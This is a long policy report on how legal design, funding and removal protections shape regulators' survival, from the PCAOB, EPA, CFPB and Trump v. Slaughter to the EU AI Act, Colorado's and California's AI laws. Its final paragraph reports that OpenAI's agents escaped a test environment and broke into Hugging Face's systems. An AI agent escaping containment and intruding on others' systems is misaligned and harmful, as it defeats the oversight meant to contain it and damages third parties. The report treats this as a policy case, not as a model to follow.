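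She barely criticizes the board itself, which she treats as outside her subject. By her count, it was also the part of the bill that House members discussed most. Its design made it strong. Members serve staggered five-year terms, and only two of the five may be accountants. A fee on listed companies and audit firms funds it, so it does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget. By 2014 it had more than 600 staff.

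The board's weak point was a clause that let the SEC dismiss its members only for misconduct or similar cause. An accounting firm and a campaign group sued, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that this put the board too far beyond the president's control, since the SEC's own commissioners were also thought to be protected from dismissal. The plaintiffs wanted the whole act thrown out, but the Court removed only that clause.

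That repair saved the board but made it much easier to take over. An SEC led by Democrats dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, and one led by Republicans pushed out a later chair in 2025. The House also voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC as part of a budget bill, but the proposal failed because it broke the Senate's rules for such bills. Coates (2025) was still testifying about the act to a House committee that June. At the start of 2026, the SEC appointed a new chair and a mostly new board, with a budget about 9% smaller. Funding from fees had protected the board from Congress's budget process, but not from the SEC, which has to approve its spending.

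### Why did the Environmental Protection Agency last?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the best example of a strong institution that was founded quickly. An advisory council recommended it to President Nixon in April 1970. In July he sent Congress a reorganization plan that would take effect unless either chamber voted it down within 60 days. Neither did, and the agency opened on 2 December. Congress has never passed a conventional founding statute for it, yet it has lasted for more than half a century.

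The plan that created the EPA brought together units for air pollution, water pollution, pesticides and radiation from several departments, so the agency began with more than 5,000 staff who already knew the work. The Department of Homeland Security also inherited experienced staff, but the EPA's units, unlike Homeland Security's, all had broadly the same purpose. The plan also moved some units out of departments with competing aims. Pesticide approval, for example, had been in the Department of Agriculture, whose main job was to help farmers grow more. The Coast Guard's environmental work, by contrast, moved into a department with competing aims when it joined Homeland Security in 2003.

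Strong laws soon followed. On the last day of 1970, Nixon signed a Clean Air Act that set deadlines and let private citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it missed them. A major law on water pollution came in 1972. Congress had in effect split the task, starting with a fast and fairly simple reorganization and leaving the difficult rules to bills that its committees had been working on separately. The agency also acted publicly from the start. Within days of its opening, its first head, William Ruckelshaus, threatened Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit with legal action over their sewage.

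These things mattered when a government hostile to the EPA took office. Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Burford, set out to shrink the agency, and its budget and enforcement both fell sharply. Cuéllar describes how such efforts met resistance from legislators, courts and a public that supported regulation. Burford resigned under pressure in 1983, and Ruckelshaus came back to rebuild the agency. By then it had spent a decade building a constituency of environmental groups that could sue, state officials who ran its programmes and companies that had already paid for pollution-control equipment.

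The protection has limits. In July 2025 the EPA announced plans to cut its staff from about 16,200 to 12,400. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its main climate rules. Presidents also cannot currently copy Nixon's method, because the law that let them reorganize agencies this way lapsed in the 1980s. A president could still move offices within a department, but creating a new independent agency for AI would require an act of Congress.

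### Is speed to blame?

Neither Lewis nor Boin and colleagues recorded how long founders spent designing each agency, so their estimates cannot isolate the effect of speed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows a small check within a single law, because Romano counted how many legislators spoke about each part of the bills, and Coates and Srinivasan describe what had become of each part by 2014.

| Provision | House speakers, April 2002 | Senate speakers, July 2002 | Position by 2014 |
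|---|---|---|---|
| New audit regulator | 24 | 21 | Running, without removal protection |
| Limits on consulting by auditors | 15 | 21 | In force |
| Certification of accounts and controls | 6 | 9 | Partly loosened |
| Independent audit committees | 0 | 8 | In force |
| Ban on loans to executives | 0 | 6 | In force |

The two provisions that nobody mentioned in the House survived unchanged, while a court struck down a clause of the most debated one. Five provisions are far too few to prove anything, and the number of speakers is a crude measure of how much care went into each. But the pattern fits Ragusa's finding that Congress seldom repeals laws because they are defective. Regulators and legislators loosened only one rule, the one that cost companies the most.

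A larger study would have to separate the effects of haste from those of broad support. Laws often pass quickly because there is a crisis and few legislators dare to vote against them. The Senate, for example, passed the final Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to none. Such broad support probably helps a law survive, so it could hide any harm done by haste. The study would need to compare laws with similar subjects and similar support whose drafters had very different amounts of time.

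Until someone makes that comparison, these cases suggest that hasty design more often makes an institution work badly than causes it to close. The NRA did fail partly because of bad design, since its founders gave it powers that a court would not accept and a task it could not do. Finding faults like these is worth an extra month even in an emergency, and a few good constitutional lawyers can find many of them in less time. The homeland security department has operated with its faults for more than twenty years. For an AI regulator, surviving with serious faults may be more dangerous than closing, because a regulator with a budget can reassure the public even if it would not notice a dangerous model.

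The choice of examples can easily tilt this judgement. Most people who know of the New Deal's failures know of the NRA, but few could name the Farm Credit Administration or the Foreign Trade Zones Board, which Roosevelt's government founded in the same rush and which still existed when Boin and colleagues' count ended. Hardly anyone now cites the quiet failures either, such as the Textile Labor Relations Board, which lasted three years. Romano's own list of crisis laws includes a 1921 act on grain trading that she considers thoroughly misguided. The Supreme Court struck it down the following year, and within months Congress passed a corrected version, which grew into today's federal regulation of futures markets.

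## Can legal independence protect an AI regulator from the next government?

Founders who have no time to win over their opponents can try to protect a new body by law instead. In the US, that protection is now weaker than it used to be. A statute can still make an AI regulator hard to abolish and give it its own funding. But since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, a statute probably can't stop a president from dismissing the regulator's leaders.

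### What each legal protection blocks

Fixed terms slow a takeover through appointments. If five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, a new president can normally fill about one seat a year, so gaining a majority may take two or three years. But a fixed term alone only limits how long an official may stay and doesn't prevent early dismissal. In 1897 the Supreme Court let a president dismiss a federal prosecutor before his four-year term ended.

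For-cause removal protection means the president can dismiss an official only for neglect or misconduct, so the official can go on opening cases that the president dislikes. This makes it harder for a president to weaken the agency by replacing its leaders or to force a change in its mission.

A party-balance rule keeps some members of the minority party on the commission that runs an agency. They can't outvote the majority, but they see the staff's work and can publish a dissent when the majority drops a case, which makes it harder for the majority to change the agency's mission quietly. A president can get around the rule by leaving the minority's seats empty.

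If a regulator has its own funding, such as a fee on the companies it regulates, Congress can't close it by leaving it out of the yearly budget, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. But the funding doesn't help if the head of the agency refuses to spend it.

Detailed statutory duties give some protection against non-enforcement. A court can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but it will not usually order the agency to do its job well. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has also held that courts cannot review most decisions not to bring an enforcement case. A duty to publish test results within 60 days of a model's release is therefore much safer from non-enforcement than a duty to "oversee frontier developers".

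Congress and the president can still repeal the whole law together despite these protections. The protections matter because a hostile executive can usually weaken the regulator without a repeal. Most of CAISI's troubles in 2026 came from decisions that the White House or the Commerce Department made alone.

### Does insulation make agencies worse?

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that Americans don't design their agencies to be effective. A group that was sure of holding power would hire good people, give them a clear goal and let them use their judgement. But if its opponents win the next election, they can direct how the agency uses that freedom. So the group protects the agency from them by writing detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into the law, even though it knows these also restrict its own allies and make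 the agency less effective.

Opponents then weaken the agency's design further. An American bill has to get past committees, two chambers and a president, so its sponsors usually need some votes from people who would prefer no agency at all. Those people ask for divided authority, long hearings and heavy burdens of proof. The workplace safety law of 1970, for example, gave inspections to the Labor Department, research to the health department and appeals to a separate commission. Two years later, Congress told the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to invite outsiders to draft safety standards before it wrote its own. The commission produced very few standards in its first years, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1981.

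Both pressures would affect an AI law. Sponsors who fear the next president might write a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which the rules apply to a model) into the statute so that no later regulator could raise it. The regulator then couldn't lower it either if smaller models became dangerous. Opponents might agree to the bill only if the regulator had to prove danger at a formal hearing before delaying a release. If Moe is right, two more years of negotiation would not necessarily improve the design, because both sides would have more time to add such clauses.

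Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, in articles from 1987 and 1989, thought the same kinds of rules were useful. Suppose that after a law passes, the agency drifts from the bargain behind it in a direction that half of the coalition likes. That half will block any attempt at correction, so the threat of correction won't deter the agency. The coalition can protect the bargain better by deciding in advance who must receive notice, who may take part and who has to prove what. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, sums up this work as showing that the design of a process can substitute for watching the agency afterwards.

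For AI, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than who runs the regulator. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the chemicals law of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and over the next four decades it restricted only a handful of those already on sale. If AI developers need approval before release, an understaffed regulator delays their products, which gives them a reason to lobby for more staff. Drug companies did roughly that in 1992, when they accepted fees to pay for more reviewers. If the regulator has to prove danger, understaffing suits developers. But an approval rule would also attract the fiercest opposition, and a government friendly to developers could approve everything.

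Whether a procedure counts as damage or as a useful promise depends partly on the alternative. Moe compares a burdened agency with one that its founders designed to work. For McCubbins and his colleagues, the alternative may be that no deal is reached. The record of environmental deadlines offers some support for both views. Richard Lazarus, a law professor, reported in 1991 that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it, and lawsuits over missed deadlines often determined the agency's priorities. But those lawsuits also let outsiders push the agency to act under the Reagan administration, when its leaders wanted it to do less.

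Rui de Figueiredo's 2002 article "Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation" examines which groups would accept this trade. Moe's argument suggests that any group that might lose power will insulate its policies. In de Figueiredo's model, only electorally weak groups do this when they happen to win, because strong groups expect to return to power soon after a loss.

A stripped-down version shows why. Suppose a group expects to govern for a share *q* of future years. Its programme is worth 1 in each of those years and nothing in the others. Insulation destroys a share *c* of the programme's value but lets the rest continue whoever governs. The group gains from insulating when

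1 − c > q

A group that expects to govern 30% of the time would accept rules that destroy up to 70% of the programme's value, while one that expects to govern 80% of the time would accept a loss of at most 20%. De Figueiredo later found some support for this reasoning in the American states, where fiscal conservatives who feared losing power were more likely to give governors a veto over individual spending items.

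AI safety advocates look like a weak group in this sense, because they have no party of their own and their influence rises after a scare and then fades. The model predicts that they will want the most insulation when they have the least time to design it.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US laws against unfair competition and consumer deception. Congress gave it five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and let presidents remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of those grounds and told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

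Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same clause for the same agency. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president so that voters know whom to blame for how officials carry out the laws. He argued that a president cannot answer for subordinates he cannot dismiss. Roberts also relied on history, above all a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that presidents could remove the heads of the new departments. The 1935 decision, *Humphrey's*, had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC as a helper of Congress and the courts that used no executive power. Roberts found that description "almost fictional" even for its time, and the FTC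 now enforces about 80 statutes. The Court overruled anything that remained of *Humphrey's*.

He identified three powers that made the FTC's work executive: writing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them in federal court. A regulator that could fine an AI developer or delay a release would almost certainly have at least one of these.

A body with none of these powers might still have leaders who are protected from removal. The opinion allows Congress to create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and mentions an earlier case about powers of an "investigative and informative nature". An office that tested models and reported to Congress could perhaps qualify. But Congress could defund it, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment, and another body would have to handle enforcement.

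The majority also exempted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from its ruling, because the early national banks had operated outside full presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part. On the same day, a different 5–4 majority kept Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her job. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the president had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. The justices did not settle what counts as good cause for firing a governor, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out, so even this exception has unclear limits. An AI regulator could not plausibly claim a similar link to the early national banks.

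Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution does not address removal and leaves the question to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC, and Congress had built dozens of them on the Court's assurance that they were lawful. She accepted that accountability to the president matters, but thought stability and impartiality matter too. Her most relevant practical warning for anybody drafting an AI law is that, without removal protection, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short any fixed term. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled.

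Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers believing that presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. Congress could need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take those powers back over a veto. Gorsuch would have courts enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. He wrote only for himself, but a vague mandate to "ensure the safety of frontier models" would be an obvious target for a challenge under those limits.

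### How much independence was there to lose?

Commissions had become less independent well before the ruling. In "Not-So Independent Agencies" (2008), Neal Devins and David Lewis argued that party polarization had changed how commissioners behaved. When the parties' views overlapped, a president could often appoint moderates from the other party. As the parties moved apart, the opposition's senators pressed for committed partisans. A commission would then resist a new president while the other party held most of its seats, and follow the president closely once the president's party gained the majority.

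Devins and Lewis drew partly on a survey of federal executives, whose impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison of agencies' actual decisions would be. On their account, independence mostly delayed presidential control. A delay can help a young agency, which needs time to hire people and gain allies before a hostile president takes over, though for the FTC's Democrats it lasted about two months.

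Custom had also provided some of the old protection. Gorsuch noted that the law on the Securities and Exchange Commission never restricted the removal of its members, but that presidents had generally treated them as protected anyway. Lewis's estimates for fixed terms and party balance reflect both that custom and the 1935 ruling, so a new agency should expect less from fixed terms and party balance than those estimates suggest.

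### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is an example of an agency that lost its removal protection but kept its separate funding. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise lenders and enforce consumer law. Its single director had a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for cause. The bureau could also draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without asking Congress each year.

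The founders had made concessions, much as Moe would expect. A council of other regulators could veto the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote, and most car dealers were exempt from its authority. Opponents wanted more, and 44 Republican senators said in 2011 that they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the single head with a commission and funded the bureau through the yearly budget. President Obama had to appoint the first director without a Senate vote in January 2012, claiming that the Senate was in recess.

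The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first lost its director's protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not give the sole head of such an agency that protection, but it allowed the bureau to continue operating. The bureau's formal place in the Federal Reserve System made no difference, so a sponsor could not expect to protect an AI regulator by attaching it to the central bank. The first president to benefit was Joe Biden, a Democrat, who asked for the director's resignation on the day he took office.

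In 2024 the Court upheld the funding by seven votes to two, holding that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies the source and purpose of public money. The ruling helps the case for funding an AI regulator through fees.

In February 2025 President Trump, whose administration was hostile to the bureau, dismissed its director. The new acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, and the staff union went to court. That July, Congress nearly halved the bureau's funding cap in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

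GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published by Congress's audit office on 1 December 2026, describes the bureau's condition:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Examinations under way | 83% closed |
| Existing enforcement cases | 57% dismissed or withdrawn |
| New enforcement cases under the new priorities | 1, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically |
| Staff, January 2025 to July 2026 | Down almost 40%, through retirements and voluntary departures |
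| Further cuts proposed in 2026 | 67% of the workforce, held up in court |

The bureau told GAO that the changes reduced regulatory burdens and kept it within its statutory authority. It did not answer questions about trends in its supervision, so Congress knows little about the effects of the changes.

The law did delay the layoffs. In June 2026 a federal appeals court declined to let them proceed immediately and sent the plan to a trial judge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. In July, Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that the judge had approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. The president's nominee told senators that month that he had an "open mind" about staff numbers.

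The bureau therefore still has its powers, a source of money and more than half of its staff, so a friendlier director could start rebuilding it without a new law. But its enforcement work has nearly stopped. An AI regulator that had lost its specialists to industry would probably recover more slowly.

### What Congress can still use

Congress has other tools, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several, including Senate confirmation for more posts, a quorum (the minimum number of members needed for an agency to act), and supermajority votes within a commission. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. The service warns that such rules could make it hard for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

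That warning is especially serious for AI safety because a veto protects against an agency that does harmful things, such as approving a dangerous model or using its powers against a company that has annoyed the president, but not against an agency that does nothing. A hostile president could even halt the agency's work by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum, which is why the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025.

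| Device | Can it block harmful action? | Can it overcome inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Partly, by keeping out some appointees | No |
| Quorum | Yes, if seats are empty | No, and it can cause inaction |
| Supermajority vote | Yes, while the minority's seats are filled | No |
| Fees from developers | No | Only by keeping money available |
| Specific duties with dates | Partly | Yes, if someone can sue |
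| No release without approval | No | Partly, because developers need decisions |

Specific duties are the most promising of these for a testing body. But someone must have the right to sue to enforce them, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury. A duty to publish can help plaintiffs meet that requirement. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had been denied information that election law entitled them to, so people denied a required AI test report might have a similar case. The courts have since become stricter about such claims.

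Job protection for ordinary staff is less secure than it was. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect officials below the top level and even the civil service. CBS News reported in August that an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges, a case that could affect federal workers generally. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that strips tens of thousands of posts of the usual protection against dismissal. AI evaluators could lose that protection too if their agency classified their jobs as policy work.

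Suppose insulation now works in only three out of ten hostile years. A group that expects to govern 30% of the time would then gain from insulation only if the rules destroyed less than about 41% of the programme's value, down from the earlier figure of 70%. The inputs are invented, but they show that founders should give up less of an agency's quality for legal protection when that protection is less reliable.

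Sponsors could still include a clause in an AI law limiting the president's power to fire the agency's leaders, since the Supreme Court has usually struck out such clauses and kept the rest of the law. They should assume the clause will fail and give the agency only powers they would trust a hostile president to hold.

### Britain, the EU and the American states

In a parliamentary system, founders can give a regulator even less legal protection. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and the House of Lords can delay a bill from the Commons for only about a year. David Cameron's government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which checked the accounts of local councils, and the commission closed in 2015 after 32 years.

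Special voting rules don't help much either. A 2011 act required a two-thirds vote of the Commons to call an early election. When Boris Johnson's government couldn't get two-thirds in 2019, it passed a new act by a simple majority and held the election anyway.

Moe and Michael Caldwell pointed out in 1994 that this weakness has a benefit. A British government gains little by writing detailed protections for an agency into law, because the next government can repeal them. The government also rarely needs to accept damaging clauses to win opponents' votes. Parliamentary governments can therefore set up simpler and more capable agencies. The AI Security Institute fits this account reasonably well, since it has almost no legal protection and has been more capable than its American counterpart.

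EU law protects rules such as the AI Act from national elections, because one new government in Paris or Berlin cannot repeal them. The European Commission would have to propose a repeal, and the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments would have to agree. The AI Office's staff have less protection, because the office is part of the Commission, which could reorganize or understaff it.

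EU law can also protect national regulators. When Hungary replaced its data protection office in 2012, it ended the head's six-year term more than two years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken the requirement for such regulators to be independent. The ruling came too late to put him back in charge. The AI Act likewise requires national authorities to work independently and have adequate resources, but a hostile government could probably do a lot of damage before a court stopped it.

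State law may offer AI regulators the strongest legal protection in the United States. *Slaughter* interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own regulators. Most states also elect their attorneys general separately, so the governor cannot dismiss the person who enforces the law. California's voters went further in 2020 by creating a privacy agency through a ballot measure. It guarantees the agency at least $10 million a year, and the legislature may amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose. A similar measure on AI could last through several changes of state government, but it would be slow to correct, and Congress could preempt it.

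### Should one government bind the next?

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that acts which try to limit later parliaments "bind not". Voters who elect a new majority expect that it can change the law, and an AI statute that only its authors' allies can amend would prevent it from doing so.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the traditional rule in the article cited at the start for its definition of entrenchment. They argued that legislatures bind their successors all the time by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay, signing long contracts and building dams. If those decisions are legitimate, it is hard to see why a statute that protects itself from repeal should be forbidden. Such a statute might also let a government make promises that people can rely on.

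John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that a temporary majority has no right to make repeal harder for later ones. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed a compromise the same year, in which a legislature could require a supermajority for repeal only if it had passed the original law by the same supermajority. The US Senate already works a little like this, because most bills and most repeals need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Budget bills are the exception, which is how Congress could cut the CFPB's funding with a simple majority.

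Laws designed to make institutions hard to abolish have a poor record. The Affordable Care Act allowed Congress to abolish the cost-control board it created only through a resolution introduced in early 2017 and passed by three-fifths of each chamber. Congress let that deadline pass, then abolished the board with an ordinary law in February 2018, before any president had appointed a member.

A law can also bind later governments through its practical effects, which Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. A profitable audit industry, for example, may constrain them more than a supermajority clause would, yet no court would strike down an AI law for creating that industry. This makes the debate harder to settle, because anyone who objects to binding successors should also object to much of ordinary politics or explain why only legal entrenchment is wrong.

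The fairest test of a legal protection may be whether it prevents a later majority from deciding or only makes it decide in the open. Congress could still repeal a duty to test models and publish the results, but its members would have to vote for the repeal. Hollowing out an agency avoids that vote, as when most of the CFPB's enforcement cases ended without Congress voting to end them. Roberts has a serious answer, which is that voters can punish a president for what an agency does or fails to do if the president clearly controls it. That works best when the failure is visible, and until something went wrong, voters would have trouble noticing that a government had quietly stopped testing AI models.

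Peterson raises a different worry in the April 2026 article, that a bad successor may find inherited safeguards useful. The model concerns governments that use AI to help make administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, officials set standard criteria, keep records and run each proposed action through a check that returns "pass" or "flag". These safeguards come first, then agencies adopt AI procedures under pressure to modernize, and then a successor, who with some probability is an autocrat, inherits the whole system.

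The system should pass clearly lawful actions and flag clearly unlawful ones, but many actions are contestable. A successor with inside access can keep revising a contestable action until it passes, and learn where the boundary lies. Peterson finds that once the system deters blatant violations, making it both easier to audit and more standardized can increase the danger. Later democratic governments may also find the procedures hard to undo. An AI regulator could have a similar problem if its statute fixed a test protocol. A new head could help a favoured company adjust its model until it passed, then announce that the law had been followed.

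A regulator with no fixed procedure is even easier to abuse, because its head can approve the favoured model without any test. Written procedures at least leave records that a court, a journalist or a later government can examine. Peterson does not oppose audits or standards, but wants designers to ask how useful their safeguards would be to a hostile insider. The danger also depends on open violations being hard to get away with, and at the CFPB the new leadership announced different priorities and closed the cases. For now, open abandonment of enforcement looks like the bigger threat in the US. An AI law could still guard against quiet manipulation of the tests by letting a second body, such as a state agency or the British institute, choose some of them, so that a new head in Washington would not control the whole standard.

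## What went wrong in AI laws written quickly?

A law can run into problems long before its opponents win an election. By the end of 2026, the EU had delayed a large part of its AI Act, Colorado had replaced its AI law, and California was preparing to strengthen the one it had passed a year earlier. The governors who had signed the Colorado and California laws were still in office.

### The EU AI Act

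The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules according to how people use AI. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and place heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do thousands of tasks, and the draft had no separate rules for them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half into the EU's work on its AI Act. The European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products the following June. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, and negotiators settled the dispute in three days of talks that December. Under the deal, providers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Providers of the most capable models would also have to test for serious risks,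 report incidents and secure their models against theft. The negotiators left the details to a code of practice that outside experts would draft.

These hurried rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, although the code of practice came out only three weeks earlier, more than two months late. The act's bans had applied since February. DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that both the bans and these rules stayed in place when the EU amended the act in 2026.

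The delayed duties were ones the Commission had planned since 2021. The act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies would normally comply by following harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can check. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025).

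The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on the grounds that standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. By then, companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money that companies betting on a delay had saved.

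Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) The regulation confirms that if a company sells one unit before the date, it may go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Hiring and credit software put on the market during the sixteen-month delay can now qualify for that exemption.

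Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. These were the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, so under its plan the duties could have started earlier but not later. Legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty, and they may have to delay again if the standards are late again.

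LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has suggested a different condition for starting a rule. In its example, a ban on exporting certain risky models would begin a month after the US Commerce Secretary finds that an automated tool can identify the models the ban covers. The tool would have to be wrong at most 1% of the time and cost at most $10,000 per model. Such a tool would exist only once AI was fairly advanced, so the rule would be unlikely to start much too early. LawAI concedes that a hostile administration could delay the finding. A latest start date, like the Commission's, would keep such a delay from holding up the rule indefinitely.

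The EU case is a poor example of haste ruining a law. Negotiators rushed the general-purpose rules but gave them a simple means of compliance that a small group could prepare in under a year. The high-risk rules had years of preparation but depended on standards committees and 27 governments all meeting their deadlines.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was not a safety law for frontier models, but it shows what can happen when a state passes an AI law and plans to fix it later. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session.

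Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May and published a list of reservations at the same time. He feared that its complicated compliance rules would hold back the technology industry. He also objected that it covered discriminatory results regardless of a company's intent, whereas in his view discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. He urged legislators to improve the act before it took effect on 1 February 2026, and said he would prefer a national law.

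In spring 2025 the main sponsor introduced a bill to amend Colorado's AI act, but withdrew it about a week later because industry and consumer groups could not agree on it. Legislators tried again that August in a special session Polis had called mainly for the state budget. Talks broke down over how to divide liability between companies that make AI systems and companies that use them, so the legislature only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. In December a federal executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's. The state replaced its act in May 2026, as Gaikwad and colleagues record, before the main duties had taken effect.

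After two years of argument, Colorado's 2024 act had still not taken effect, so nobody knew whether it would have worked. No company had completed a compulsory assessment, and no rejected applicant had used the right to appeal. The act therefore had few defenders with something to lose. Its opponents had a start date to organize against and a governor who had agreed from the beginning that the act needed changes. People mostly used the long gap between the signing and the start date to renegotiate the act, although such gaps are meant to give them time to prepare.

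If Colorado had waited for agreement, it might have passed no law. Colorado's sponsors had borrowed heavily from a Connecticut bill that had taken longer to prepare. The Connecticut bill failed in 2024 after the governor threatened a veto, and a revised version failed in 2025.

### California's extra year

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill also put duties on the auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

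Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his request for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts to advise on those rules.

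The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. One of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had earlier studied the homeland security merger. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving government the means to check it.

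Wiener was already working on a smaller bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it along the lines of the report, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A committee strengthened it further that month, according to a California State Assembly analysis, by requiring developers to state the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous and to disclose when a model passes that level. Over the next two months, industry won substantial concessions. A later Assembly analysis lists changes that removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

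| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reportable incidents | Included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe | Mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, after advice |

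Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, concluded that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues instead that the law is workable because its scope is modest, and suggests that other states could copy it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

The only part of the design that the extra year clearly improved seems to be the new duties to publish information. The year did make the bill passable, which mattered a lot because the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law. But it did not fix the flaw Newsom gave as his reason for the veto, which was that the earlier bill covered only the biggest models. SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure and also limited the heaviest duties to companies with large revenues.

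In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because nobody was hurt, a break-in like this may fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident that a company must report to the state. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it.

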